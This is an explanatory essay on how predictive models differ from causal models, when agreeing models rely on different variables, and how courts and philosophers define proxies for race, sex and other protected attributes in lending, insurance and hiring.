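# Agreement between predictive models, proxy variables and causal interpretability

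## Prediction, causation and three kinds of agreement

A predictive model is a rule, usually learned from data, that uses what is known about a case to predict an outcome. Lenders use such models to predict who will repay, hospitals to predict which patients will die within the week, and American courts to predict which defendants will reoffend. Several models often exist for the same task, and when they give the same answers, people tend to trust those answers more. But two models can give the same answers while depending on different variables. Some of those variables may have no effect on the outcome, and some may be proxies for a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability that law or ethics restricts as a basis for decisions. Judging how much trust agreement deserves therefore requires knowing which variables the models depend on and how those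 variables relate to the causes of the outcome. Research on causal interpretability studies both questions.

### What a predictive model learns

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) distinguishes prediction from description and causal inference. In its example of prediction, a researcher wants to predict infant mortality from clinical and lifestyle records collected during pregnancy. The researcher chooses the inputs and the outcome and finds a suitable database. An algorithm can then do the rest, given some measure of how well its predictions match the records. Nobody has to know why any infant dies, and the only condition on the inputs is that they come before the outcome.

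The algorithm estimates a conditional probability. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, write it as P(Y | X = x), the probability of the outcome Y among cases whose features X have the values x. Developers check the estimate on held-out data, cases from the same source that they did not use for training.

For prediction, a correlate works as well as a cause. When atmospheric pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. The mercury doesn't affect the weather, but anyone who watches it can forecast storms. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that an effect can also predict its cause. For example, a program that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from a photograph of the retina relies on damage the disease has already done. A correlate can be a better input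 than the cause if the cause is hard to measure.

The difference matters when someone wants to act on a prediction. A previous hospital stay may help to predict which heart patients will die, but, as Hernán and colleagues remark, nobody would propose to save lives by ending hospital admissions. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the same point about the mathematics. A predictive rule aims at small errors on the cases it will meet, while a causal analysis aims at a different quantity, such as the average effect of a treatment, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2011) described the opposite confusion in whole disciplines that fit models for causal explanation and assume that a model which explains well will also predict well.

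The distinction between prediction and causation hardly matters in some settings, such as the game of Go. A Go program is given the rules and can play against itself as often as needed, so its predictions already cover what would happen after any move. In medicine and lending, the rules are only partly known, and most of the experiments that would reveal them are slow, expensive or unethical.

### Causal graphs, confounders and interventions

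A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly cause which. In the graph for the barometer, arrows run from atmospheric pressure to the mercury and to the storm, but no arrow joins the mercury and the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses this case to explain what the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called screening off. Among days on which the pressure has dropped, the barometer reading makes no further difference to the chance of a storm, because the association between mercury and storm is due entirely to their common cause.

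A common cause of this kind is called a confounder when it distorts an estimate of one variable's effect on another. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation may be more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Comparing people who enrolled with those who didn't, without accounting for these differences, then mixes the effect of the programme with the effects of education and motivation.

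*On the definition of a confounder* (2013) compares several candidate definitions and opts for "a pre-exposure covariate that is a member of some minimally sufficient adjustment set". Such a variable precedes the exposure under study and belongs to a set that removes the bias when analysts adjust for it, and every member of that set is needed to do so. A variable that can help reduce the bias but never help eliminate it is called a "surrogate" or "proxy" confounder. This kind of proxy stands in for a confounder and need not be related to a protected attribute.

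An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the system. Deleting every arrow that points into the variable represents this on the graph, because the variable's usual causes no longer determine it. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y given that X was observed to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y given that an intervention set X to x.

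The two numbers can differ widely. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a woman has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on her migraines. But she is probably deficient on a day when she eats one, so her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on those days and 0.12 on days when she doesn't. If someone else decides whether she eats a banana, her eating one no longer gives any information about her potassium, and the chance of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 either way. A model that predicts her migraines should therefore use the bananas, even though changing whether she eats them would not prevent any migraines.

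The link between bananas and migraines is a spurious association, a statistical link between two variables that does not come from one causing the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, name two sources, chance and a third variable that causes both. Selection can also produce a spurious association. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives the example of a collection limited to films with many reviews. If only excellent horror films get that many reviews, but most romantic comedies do, horror will be associated with high scores in the collection, whether or not it is among all films.

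The word "spurious" misleadingly suggests that a correlation is unreal or useless. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated although neither affects the other. Bell and Wang note that a model which predicted tides from night-time light might do quite well, because the moon affects both in a stable way. They also found that machine-learning researchers seldom apply the causal definition of "spurious". Researchers tend instead to call a correlation spurious when it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, differs from what a human would use, or does harm. A non-causal correlation can have none of these problems, so the label alone does little to settle whether a model should use it.

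### A lending example

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 loan applicants have a high debt burden, and that debt causes default: 80% of the applicants with high debt default, compared with 5% of the others. The lender also records whether each applicant lives in a flagged postcode. Suppose that ethnic group affects where applicants live, and also affects their debt because some groups have had to pay more for credit. The causal graph then has arrows from ethnic group to postcode and to debt, and from debt to default, but none from postcode to default. Postcode matches debt burden for 950 of the applicants. Of the other 50, 25 have high debt but live outside the flagged postcodes, and 25 have low debt but live inside them.

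Model A uses only debt and predicts default for everyone with high debt. Model B uses only postcode and predicts default for everyone in a flagged postcode. The table shows the four kinds of applicant and includes a second region for comparison.

| Debt burden | Postcode | Default rate | Model A | Model B | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Flagged | 80% | Default | Default | 175 | 40 |
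| High | Not flagged | 80% | Default | Repay | 25 | 160 |
| Low | Flagged | 5% | Repay | Default | 25 | 160 |
| Low | Not flagged | 5% | Repay | Repay | 775 | 640 |

In the first region, model A is correct for 160 of the 200 applicants with high debt and 760 of the other 800, or 92% overall. Model B is correct for 140 of the 175 people in the top row, 5 of the 25 in the second, about 1 of the 25 in the third and about 736 of the 775 in the last, or roughly 88% overall. The two models give the same prediction for 95% of applicants. A lender with only these figures could reasonably conclude that the models are nearly the same and that A is slightly better.

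Postcode predicts default in these data only because it is associated with debt. About 71% of applicants in flagged postcodes default, against 7% elsewhere, but within each level of debt the default rate is the same in both kinds of postcode. Debt therefore screens off postcode from default, just as pressure screens off the barometer. If the lender moved every applicant out of the flagged postcodes without changing anyone's debt, 200 people would still default.

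In the second region, 20% of people again have high debt and 20% live in flagged postcodes, but the two are independent. Debt leads to default at the same rates as before, and model A is still right 92% of the time. Model B is right about 32 + 32 + 8 + 608 = 680 applicants, or 68%. The share of cases on which the models agree also falls to 68%, though the match is a coincidence. A lender who simply predicted that everyone would repay would be right 80% of the time, more often than model B. Model B has not changed, but it depended on a link between postcode and debt that arose from who lived where in the first region and is absent in the second.

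The held-out test in the first region ranked the two models correctly, but this was partly luck. If the application forms had recorded debt wrongly for 100 people, 50 in each direction, model A would have scored 84.5% and model B would have scored higher, even though debt would still have been the only cause of default in the data.

The two models differ in their reliance, the degree to which a model's output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Changing an applicant's debt from low to high changes only model A's prediction, and changing the postcode changes only model B's. Reliance is a fact about the model and does not establish whether the variable has any effect in the world. Postcode is the cause of model B's output even though it has no effect on default.

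The phrase "causal interpretability" is used for both matters, which can cause confusion. Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, apply it to explanations of the model's own decision, such as whether an applicant's race or gender caused the system to refuse a loan. Li and colleagues call a model causally interpretable when its predictions respond to changed inputs as the outcome would if someone changed those things in reality. They show that this holds, given some technical assumptions, if the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects. However good its held-out score, Model B does not meet this condition because it leaves out debt.

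### Equal accuracy, equal predictions, equal reasons

People who say that two models agree may mean that the models are equally accurate, that they give the same prediction for each case, or that they give it for the same reasons.

Equal accuracy is the easiest kind of agreement to check. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the usual procedure of scoring both models on one task and subtracting, but cautions that a single number per model obscures finer differences in behaviour. For a yes-or-no outcome, two models disagree about a case exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so the share of disagreements can be as large as the sum of their error rates. Two lending models that both scored 92% could disagree about 160 applicants in 1,000 if they never erred on the same person. The choice of model would then decide whether those 160 people got a loan, and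 the lender would have no reason based on accuracy to prefer either model.

In the stricter sense, two models agree when they give the same prediction for the same case. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) lists several names for disagreement in this sense: model or predictive multiplicity, the Rashomon effect and, in industry, churn. Churn occurs when a new version of a model changes predictions without improving them and disrupts whatever the company has built on the old version. A related term, the Rashomon set, refers to all the models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best one's.

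Models that agree in every case are equally accurate, but they can still be wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compared models of similar accuracy case by case. Agreement was highest on cases that most of the models got right, but it was also high on some cases that they got wrong, which the paper attributes to a bias the models share. In the lending example, A and B agree on 950 applicants and are both wrong about roughly 74 of them.

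Two models have the same reasons for their predictions when they rely on the same variables to the same degree. Neither similar accuracy nor frequent agreement guarantees this. Models A and B have accuracies within four percentage points of each other and agree on 95% of cases, but they share no inputs.

The same thing happens on real datasets, though less starkly. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five standard models on each of 24 datasets. Four of the models were built from decision trees, and the fifth was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Thackshanaramana compared the models only on test cases where all five gave the same prediction, about 68% of the total. For each case, Thackshanaramana used a method called SHAP to divide each model's prediction among the input features, then ranked the features by their shares. In 35.4%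 of the pairwise comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, the paper's threshold for substantial disagreement.

The clearest example came from census data on income. For 200 people on whom two of the models agreed, the logistic regression's leading features were education, sex and age, while the tree-based model's were marital status, relationship and occupation. An auditor would flag sex after reading only the first explanation, but not after reading only the second. The tree-based model could still rely heavily on sex without using the sex column, because the relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife".

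The 35.4% is only an indirect measure of reliance, because SHAP shares are one way to assign credit among features. Thackshanaramana also used one SHAP algorithm for the tree-based models and another for the logistic regression, so part of the gap between those two kinds of model may come from the difference in algorithms. But the tree-based models shared an algorithm, and their rankings still correlated at only 0.68 on average.

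Two models can give the same output in every tested case and still rely on their inputs differently. Reliance is how a model's output responds to changes in its inputs, so two models that gave the same output for every conceivable combination of inputs would also have the same reliance. But tests use only the combinations that appear in the data, and the models can differ on the rest.

### When two variables never come apart

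Suppose now that the 50 mismatched applicants do not exist, so everyone with high debt lives in a flagged postcode and nobody else does. Models A and B then give the same prediction for all 1,000 people, and both score 92%. Held-out cases from the same region contain no mismatches either, so testing on them cannot distinguish the models, however large the sample. Model B would still fail in the second region, where model A would remain accurate.

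Even an imperfect coincidence can make the models hard to tell apart. If one applicant in a thousand were mismatched, a held-out test on 1,000 people would contain about one case that could distinguish the models, and their expected difference in accuracy would be less than a tenth of a percentage point.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. They connect the problem to a lack of positivity, the term in causal inference for when some combinations of values have no chance of occurring. If the procedure selects only on held-out performance, it has no basis for choosing among these models, so the choice depends on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training. The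 chosen model may behave quite differently from the others once it is in use.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. At least three rules solved the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position, since stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Testing the network on new pictures made in the same way could not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers broke the link between position and object, its performance fell to random guessing, which showed that it had learned to go by position.

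Larger networks and more data do not remove the problem. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image networks on 60,000 examples of coloured digits in which the ink's hue tracked the digit's size. The networks made no errors on held-out images. The researchers then edited single digits, and the networks' answers differed from the labels based on the digits' shapes on 26% of the edits. Labelling by hue alone would have differed from the shape-based labels just as often.

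The same kind of edit makes the two lending models disagree. Given an invented applicant with high debt and an unflagged postcode, model A predicts default and model B predicts repayment, which shows that they rely on different variables. To find out which prediction is correct, the lender would need records of whether real applicants like this one repaid.

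## What makes a variable a proxy for a protected attribute

Model B in the lending example predicts default from postcode and does not take ethnic group as an input. Because ethnic group affects where people live, a lender who used model B would turn down some ethnic groups more often than others. It is harder to settle whether the lender would also be using postcode as a proxy for ethnic group, because courts, philosophers and computer scientists define a proxy in several ways, and the definitions conflict about this case and most others.

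### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

What counts as a proxy matters in American law, which distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently on the basis of a protected attribute, as when an employer refuses to hire women. Disparate impact means using a rule that does not mention the attribute but disproportionately harms one group. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) explains that disparate treatment is considerably harder to justify. European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts and Binns, 2024) explains that a defendant accused of direct discrimination generally cannot offer an objective justification, so using a directly discriminatory algorithm is usually unlawful in itself.

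A lender that uses postcode may have to justify a disparate impact. If postcode is a proxy for race, the lender could arguably be treated as though it had used race itself. Lenders have to decide whether a variable is a proxy before any court does. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which staff review a model's inputs using both judgement and ad hoc statistics, and often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, complains that regulators have given no precise guidance on what belongs on the red list.

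### The practical problem and the hard problem

Hellman takes a distinction between two proxy problems from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson. The practical problem is how to stop a learning algorithm from relying on proxies. The hard problem is what makes one feature a proxy for another. Johnson (2024), in *The Hard Proxy Problem*, argues that the hard problem has to come first. An engineer who wants to remove proxies needs to know what counts as one.

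Five cases help to compare the proposed answers. Hellman discusses the first four.

- The law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information. The insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease.
- A bank's model, trained on data without racial labels, predicts default from postcode. The bank ends up refusing a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants.
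- A hiring model marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two women's colleges.
- A university that may not consider race gives preference to applicants who would be the first in their families to graduate. Its purpose is to admit more Black and Latino students.
- A model combines hundreds of innocuous-looking features into an internal score that matches race for everyone in the population.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) makes a distinction that helps in comparing the answers. It separates capacity, a fact about the data, which is how accurately a variable could recreate the protected attribute, from use, a fact about the model, which means that the variable helps to determine the prediction. Use is close to what the previous section called reliance. Postcode could have a high capacity to recreate race in a city even if no lender's model there uses it.

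### Shared information

On the simplest account, a variable is a proxy for an attribute if the two are statistically associated. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines the extreme case, a perfect proxy, as a variable whose value always determines the attribute's value, and vice versa. Weaker associations vary in degree, so someone has to choose a measure of strength and a threshold.

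Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposes that lawmakers adopt mutual information as the measure and apply it to the model's output. If X is race and Y is the output, their mutual information is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of race and output. The formula compares how often each combination occurs with how often it would occur if race and output were independent. In Swisher's example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The four combinations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, whereas under independence each would have 0.25. The sum is 2 × 0.4 × log₂(1.6) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.4), or about 0.278 bits, on a scale that here runs from 0 to 1. If the law set a ceiling of, say, 0.1 bits, a court would presume that the employer was discriminating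 by proxy.

The test does not require plaintiffs to identify which of a hundred inputs is responsible. But for the same reason, it cannot distinguish a stand-in for race from a cause of the outcome that is more common in one group. Suppose 80% of white loan applicants and 20% of Black applicants have low debt, and a model approves exactly the people with low debt. Its output contains the same 0.278 bits of information about race. Swisher would accept this result, since the proposal creates a presumption that the lender can try to rebut, and it deliberately disregards how the model produced its output. But as a definition of a proxy, the test comes close to restating disparate impact.

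It also misses some cases. Suppose half of all job applicants are women, one woman in a hundred attended a women's college, and a model rejects exactly those women. Everyone it rejects is a woman, but the mutual information between its output and sex is only about 0.005 bits, because the output reveals almost nothing about the other 99.5% of applicants. Swisher suggests the law could instead divide the result by the maximum possible for the attribute. That would help with rare groups, but it changes nothing in this example because the maximum is one bit.

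Sharma's test finds such pockets by looking for any value or range of a feature in which members of the group are sufficiently concentrated. Attendance at a women's college meets this condition. If the test always required 95% of the people in the pocket to belong to the group, it would require evidence about 32 times as strong for a group that makes up 3% of the population as for one that makes up half. Sharma instead fixes the strength of evidence and lets the threshold vary with the size of the group. The threshold is Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ), where B is how many times likelier a group member is than a non-member to fall in the pocket, and π is the group's share of the population. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for the larger group and 37% for the smaller.

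Sharma leaves the choice of B to the organisation. The population in which to measure the association is also a choice. Tschantz imagines a variable that has no correlation with race in the world as a whole, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. With so many options, an auditor could call almost any feature a proxy. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, avoids part of the difficulty by preferring whichever available algorithm's variables have the least total "proxy power", though lawmakers must still set a cap when two algorithms give different results.

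### Predictive power that comes from the protected attribute

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, think that correlation with a protected attribute is not enough for proxy discrimination. They count a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness to the decision-maker derives, "at least in part", from that harm. This can happen because the decision-maker wants to harm the group, or because membership in the group predicts something that the decision-maker legitimately cares about and that no permitted data capture more directly.

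In their example of the Facebook group, suppose that 40% of members carry the gene, compared with 1% of other people, and that 30% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers make a claim, whether or not they belong to the group. Then 15% of members make a claim, compared with about 5% of non-members. Once we know whether someone carries the gene, however, membership makes no difference to their chance of making a claim. The gene therefore screens off membership from claims, which makes membership a proxy for the gene.

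In the original version, the group campaigns for African Americans to have access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Charging its members higher premiums would probably affect African Americans disproportionately. But Prince and Schwarcz deny that membership is a proxy for race, because it would predict claims equally well among people of the same race. Under a correlation test, membership would count as a proxy for both attributes.

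Postcode is harder to classify. Hellman reads the definition as requiring that a variable predict the outcome *only* because of its link to the protected attribute, and objects that postcode would then not be a proxy for race. Richer and poorer people of the same race live in different places, so postcode would still help to predict repayment after the bank had taken race into account. The words "at least in part" make the definition more permissive than Hellman allows, but then whether postcode is a proxy depends on what other data the model has. If race is related to repayment only through income and debt, and the model has accurate figures for both, postcode's link to race adds little to the prediction.

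In the lending example's causal graph, only ethnic group connects postcode to debt. Within any one ethnic group, postcode therefore gives no information about default, so it is a proxy even on the strict reading. If family wealth were added to the graph, with one arrow to postcode and another to debt, postcode would no longer be a proxy on that reading, even though model B would be unchanged.

Sharma attributes a similar definition to the US Federal Reserve, under which a variable is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only through its association with the protected group. Sharma objects that this makes a variable's status depend on the outcome. The same postcode could be a proxy in a model of default but not in a model of insurance claims. This is inconvenient for a lender that wants a single list of forbidden variables, but it is not obviously a mistake. If employers used to reject equally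 good women, then attendance at Wellesley, a women's college, predicts rejection because it reveals sex. Attendance would also predict who knows the streets around Wellesley, but for different reasons.

### Causal paths and computations inside the model

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines a proxy as a descendant of the protected attribute in a causal graph, meaning a variable that can be reached from the attribute by following arrows, that the analyst has chosen to label as a proxy. The label is meant for an observable variable that correlates significantly with the attribute and that, in the analyst's view, should not affect the prediction. A variable that is not itself a proxy exhibits *potential proxy discrimination* if a directed path runs to it from the protected attribute through a proxy.

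Suppose that lenders charge more for credit in flagged postcodes. Arrows would then run from ethnic group to postcode and from postcode to debt, and if the analyst labelled postcode a proxy, debt would exhibit potential proxy discrimination. So would model A, which uses only debt. The word "potential" is there because influences can cancel. Writing R for the prediction and P for the proxy, Kilbertus and colleagues say that a model exhibits no proxy discrimination if

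P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for every pair of values p and p′, so that setting the proxy to a different value would leave the distribution of predictions unchanged.

Suppose the risk score is a × postcode + b × debt, and moving into a flagged postcode raises debt by β. The total effect of postcode on the score is then a + bβ. Deleting postcode from the model sets a to zero but leaves bβ, the part that comes through debt. The model can remove the whole effect while still using debt only if it includes postcode with a weight of −bβ. Removing the whole effect may not be desirable, since the debt is real and affects repayment however it arose.

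The account is a deliberately incomplete answer to the hard problem. It restricts the candidates to effects of the protected attribute but leaves the analyst to decide which of them are proxies. The Facebook group, the postcode and the women's college are all eligible. First-generation status is doubtful, because an applicant's race does not cause their parents' education. The causal graph would have to start with the parents' race, which may affect both their education and the applicant's race.

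Datta and colleagues define proxy use by the computations inside a program, without a causal graph of the world. Proxy use occurs when the program contains an intermediate computation whose result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. For example, suppose a bank serves four postcodes, two with mostly Black residents and two with mostly white residents. If the bank denies loans in both of the mostly Black postcodes and approves them in the others, its program has sorted people by race and used the result to make the decision. If it denies loans in one postcode of each kind, there is no proxy use, even though race could have been inferred from the information in the program.

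In a more devious version, the bank denies loans to keen applicants in the mostly Black postcodes and to lukewarm applicants in the mostly white ones. If half of each group is keen, the bank denies half of each group, so its decisions carry no information about race and it would pass Swisher's test. Yet it has refused loans to the Black applicants who wanted them and offered loans to those who would probably not have accepted. Reading the program reveals that it still computes which kind of postcode an applicant lives in. An auditor could also discover this without reading the program, by comparing equally keen applicants from the two kinds of postcode, but would have to think of checking keenness.

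A drawback of this account is that whether a program contains a proxy depends on how the program is written. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on how a function maps inputs to outputs can satisfy a set of conditions they consider natural, so they count only computations that appear in the program itself. Two programs could therefore give the same output for every possible input while only one of them contained a proxy.

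They also require the association to run in both directions, so the attribute must predict the proxy as well as the reverse. They add this requirement because, with enough inputs, almost any protected attribute can be predicted from the inputs combined, and a one-way test would count nearly every learned model as using a proxy. The two-way requirement makes the women's college a weak case, because being a woman reveals almost nothing about whether someone attended Wellesley, even though attending Wellesley reveals that someone is a woman. The Facebook group is also a weak case if most carriers of the gene have not joined.

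Under Datta and colleagues' definition, proxy use is discriminatory only if what they call a normative judgement oracle, in practice a person, decides that the use is unacceptable. They note that American courts do not treat hairstyles as proxies for race even when the correlation is high.

### Past discrimination and present intentions

Postcode seems to many people the clearest example of a proxy, but the accounts so far give only uncertain support for calling it one. Hellman earlier proposed, and then criticised, a definition under which a variable is a proxy if it correlates with a protected attribute because of a history of discrimination or injustice. Prince and Schwarcz recount that in the mid-twentieth century many American banks and insurers responded to laws against racial discrimination by refusing to serve predominantly Black areas, a practice known as redlining. Under Hellman's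 definition, this history makes postcode a proxy, whatever a present-day bank intends.

In the 2025 paper, as Hellman quotes it, Johnson defines a feature as a proxy when a decision-maker's use of it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes "initiated by acts of discrimination" against members of the protected group. Johnson considers statistical correlation a distraction, so a variable could remain a proxy after the correlation had vanished. The women's colleges fit this account reasonably well, since they exist largely because other colleges excluded women. The Facebook group doesn't fit, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them.

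First-generation status probably counts as a proxy for race on the historical account, to the extent that discrimination kept earlier generations out of college. A preference for first-generation applicants would then be a use of race, even if it was intended to help people whom past discrimination had held back. So we cannot use the account alone to distinguish a policy that prolongs an injustice from one that tries to repair it.

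Under American constitutional law, the decision-maker's intention matters most. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs. The military had barred women from most positions, and 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of", not merely "in spite of", its effect on women. Veteran status was an excellent predictor of sex, but under this test it was a proxy only if the legislature had chosen it for that reason.

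The Court treated age similarly in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), which Prince and Schwarcz discuss. An employer had fired a man whose pension was about to vest. Years of service correlate with age, but the Court treated the two as distinct unless the employer had targeted people with a certain pension status on the assumption that they were older.

Under an intention test, almost no variables in machine learning count as proxies. If nobody instructed a model to exclude a protected group, neither the Facebook group nor the learned copy of race is a proxy, however closely it matches the protected attribute. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening software and was rejected each time. Swisher reports that a court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, while his disparate-impact claims were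 still pending when Swisher wrote.

Only one of the test cases, the preference for first-generation students, involves a deliberate choice. Hellman points out that *Feeney* makes intention necessary for a proxy but does not settle whether it is sufficient. In July 2025 the US Attorney General told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria are unlawful when adopted to favour people with a protected characteristic. In *Proxy discrimination necessitates heightened scrutiny*, published by the advocacy group Pacific Legal Foundation, Culver (2025) accuses universities of using postcode and income as proxies for race since the Supreme Court ended racial preferences in admissions. Other lawyers, including Hellman, defend such policies.

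### The verdicts compared

| Account | Facebook group | Postcode in lending | Women's college | First-generation preference | Perfect learned copy of race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information overall (Swisher) | Weakly | Where races live apart | Hardly at all | Weakly | Yes |
| Shared information in any pocket (Sharma) | Yes | Where races live apart | Yes | Unlikely | Yes |
| Usefulness that comes from the attribute (Prince and Schwarcz) | Yes | Depends on what else postcode reveals | Yes, if it matters only because it reveals sex | Yes, given the university's aim | Yes |
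| Labelled descendant (Kilbertus and colleagues) | If labelled | If labelled | If labelled | Doubtful, even if labelled | If someone notices and labels it |
| Associated and influential computation (Datta and colleagues) | Weakly | If the model divides postcodes by race | Weakly | Unlikely | Yes |
| Past discrimination (Johnson) | No | Yes | Probably | Probably | Depends on the features |
| Intention (*Feeney*) | No | Only if chosen for that purpose | No | Perhaps | No |

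The first row applies Swisher's measure to the variable itself, although Swisher would apply it to the model's output. Entries such as "weakly" are estimates, because the correct entry depends on the population and the threshold.

The learned copy of race has the most support as a proxy. A perfect copy has a single value within each racial group, so it can't predict anything once race is known, and Prince and Schwarcz's test must count it as a proxy. Johnson's account supports this less clearly, because a score built from income and address would have a history of discrimination behind it, but one built from, say, musical taste and sensitivity to sunlight might not. Johnson also holds that if one of these models explicitly represents race, what it does is ordinary discrimination, and the idea of a proxy isn't needed.

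### Hellman's argument that the choice depends on a theory of discrimination

Hellman questions whether we can choose between accounts of proxies by counting the cases each gets right. Speakers use the word "proxy" for statistical, historical and intentional connections alike, and since a proxy does not exist independently of the concept, no further fact shows which use is correct. Hellman suspects that when people judge membership in the Facebook group to be a proxy for a gene, they are really judging whether the law should treat the insurer as if it had used the gene, which is a normative question that needs a normative answer.

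What counts as a proper proxy can depend on the context, and in voting it depends on what voting is for. A club member who can't attend a meeting may appoint another member as a proxy, and the two people don't need to be correlated in any way. Suppose instead that the rules let the club's president choose who votes in the absent member's place, and the absent member has no say. The person chosen is a proxy under the rules. But if the point of voting is for people to decide for themselves, nobody should treat the resulting vote as the absent member's own.

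For discrimination, Hellman thinks two questions have to be settled, one of which is what discrimination consists in. On the *reasons* view, people discriminate by race only if they themselves take race as a reason for acting. On the *causes* view, race only has to cause the difference in treatment. An employer who sincerely rejects racial preferences but unconsciously rates a Black candidate lower therefore discriminates by race on the causes view but not on the reasons view. The reasons view allows only intentional proxies, and hence almost none in machine learning. The causes view is compatible with all three kinds of connection, so choosing among them requires something more.

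Hellman argues that the law protects traits such as race and sex because treating people differently by them is especially likely to express that those people are inferior. Treating people differently by the first letter of their surname is not. On this view, a neutral variable is a proxy in the legally relevant sense if it causally connects the protected attribute to the outcome and using it expresses much the same thing as using the attribute itself. Wellesley is a proxy because excluding its graduates expresses nearly what excluding women would. First-generation status is not, because a preference for first-generation students does not demean anyone as a racial preference might. Postcode is a closer case, but Hellman thinks it is plausibly a proxy because people still associate lending exclusions by area with race.

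Prince and Schwarcz perhaps unintentionally illustrate the argument, since their definition looks right because a theory of protection supports it. They say that laws against "rational" discrimination exist mainly to prevent bad outcomes for certain groups, for instance by spreading the cost of genetic disease among everyone who buys insurance. If that is why insurers may not use genetic information, an insurer who infers it from Facebook defeats the law's purpose whether or not the practice demeans anybody.

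Hellman considers the objection that one of the descriptive accounts might still be correct, as Johnson believes. Hellman replies that Johnson tests proposed definitions partly by whether the cases feel morally dubious, assuming that dubious cases contain a meaningful link to the protected group. Hellman suspects that such intuitions already reflect judgments about how the law ought to treat the variable. This is a fair criticism of Johnson's method, but it leaves open whether a better method exists, as Hellman concedes.

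A more practical difficulty is that, on this argument, auditors can't reach a verdict until people agree on what makes discrimination wrong, which may never happen, and they have to report something in the meantime. Tschantz, who also concludes that no single definition is correct, treats proxy discrimination as several related concerns and measures each separately. An auditor can then report how well postcode predicts race, how much the model relies on postcode, and how far its decisions differ by race, without first deciding why the law protects race.

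The learned copy of race is also a problem for Hellman's expressive theory. A score computed from hundreds of obscure features has no public meaning, so using it would seem to express nothing about race, even though it has exactly the same effect as using race. Hellman might answer that the meaning changes once people discover what the score tracks. But then the same model would start to discriminate by proxy only when people made that discovery.

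### Target proxies and traits that partly constitute race or sex

The word "proxy" can also refer to a target proxy, a measurable outcome that a model predicts in place of the one that matters. None of these accounts addresses this use. A parole board cares who will commit another crime but has records only of who was convicted again, so Tschantz's example of a parole model predicts reconviction. Reconviction is a proxy for reoffending, not for race. The substitution can still harm one race more than another, as it did when a health-care algorithm used past spending to represent medical need. But the remedy for a bad target proxy is a better measure of the outcome, and removing inputs would not help.

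Some traits may be part of a protected attribute rather than proxies for it. An employer who refuses to hire anyone in a wheelchair could be treating wheelchair use as a proxy for disability, but using a wheelchair might instead be part of what having a disability is. The philosopher Lily Hu defends such a view about race, which Hellman calls "thick constructivist". According to Hu, some of the correlations a learning algorithm finds with being Black reveal what being Black socially consists in, so an algorithm that relied on them would be relying on race.

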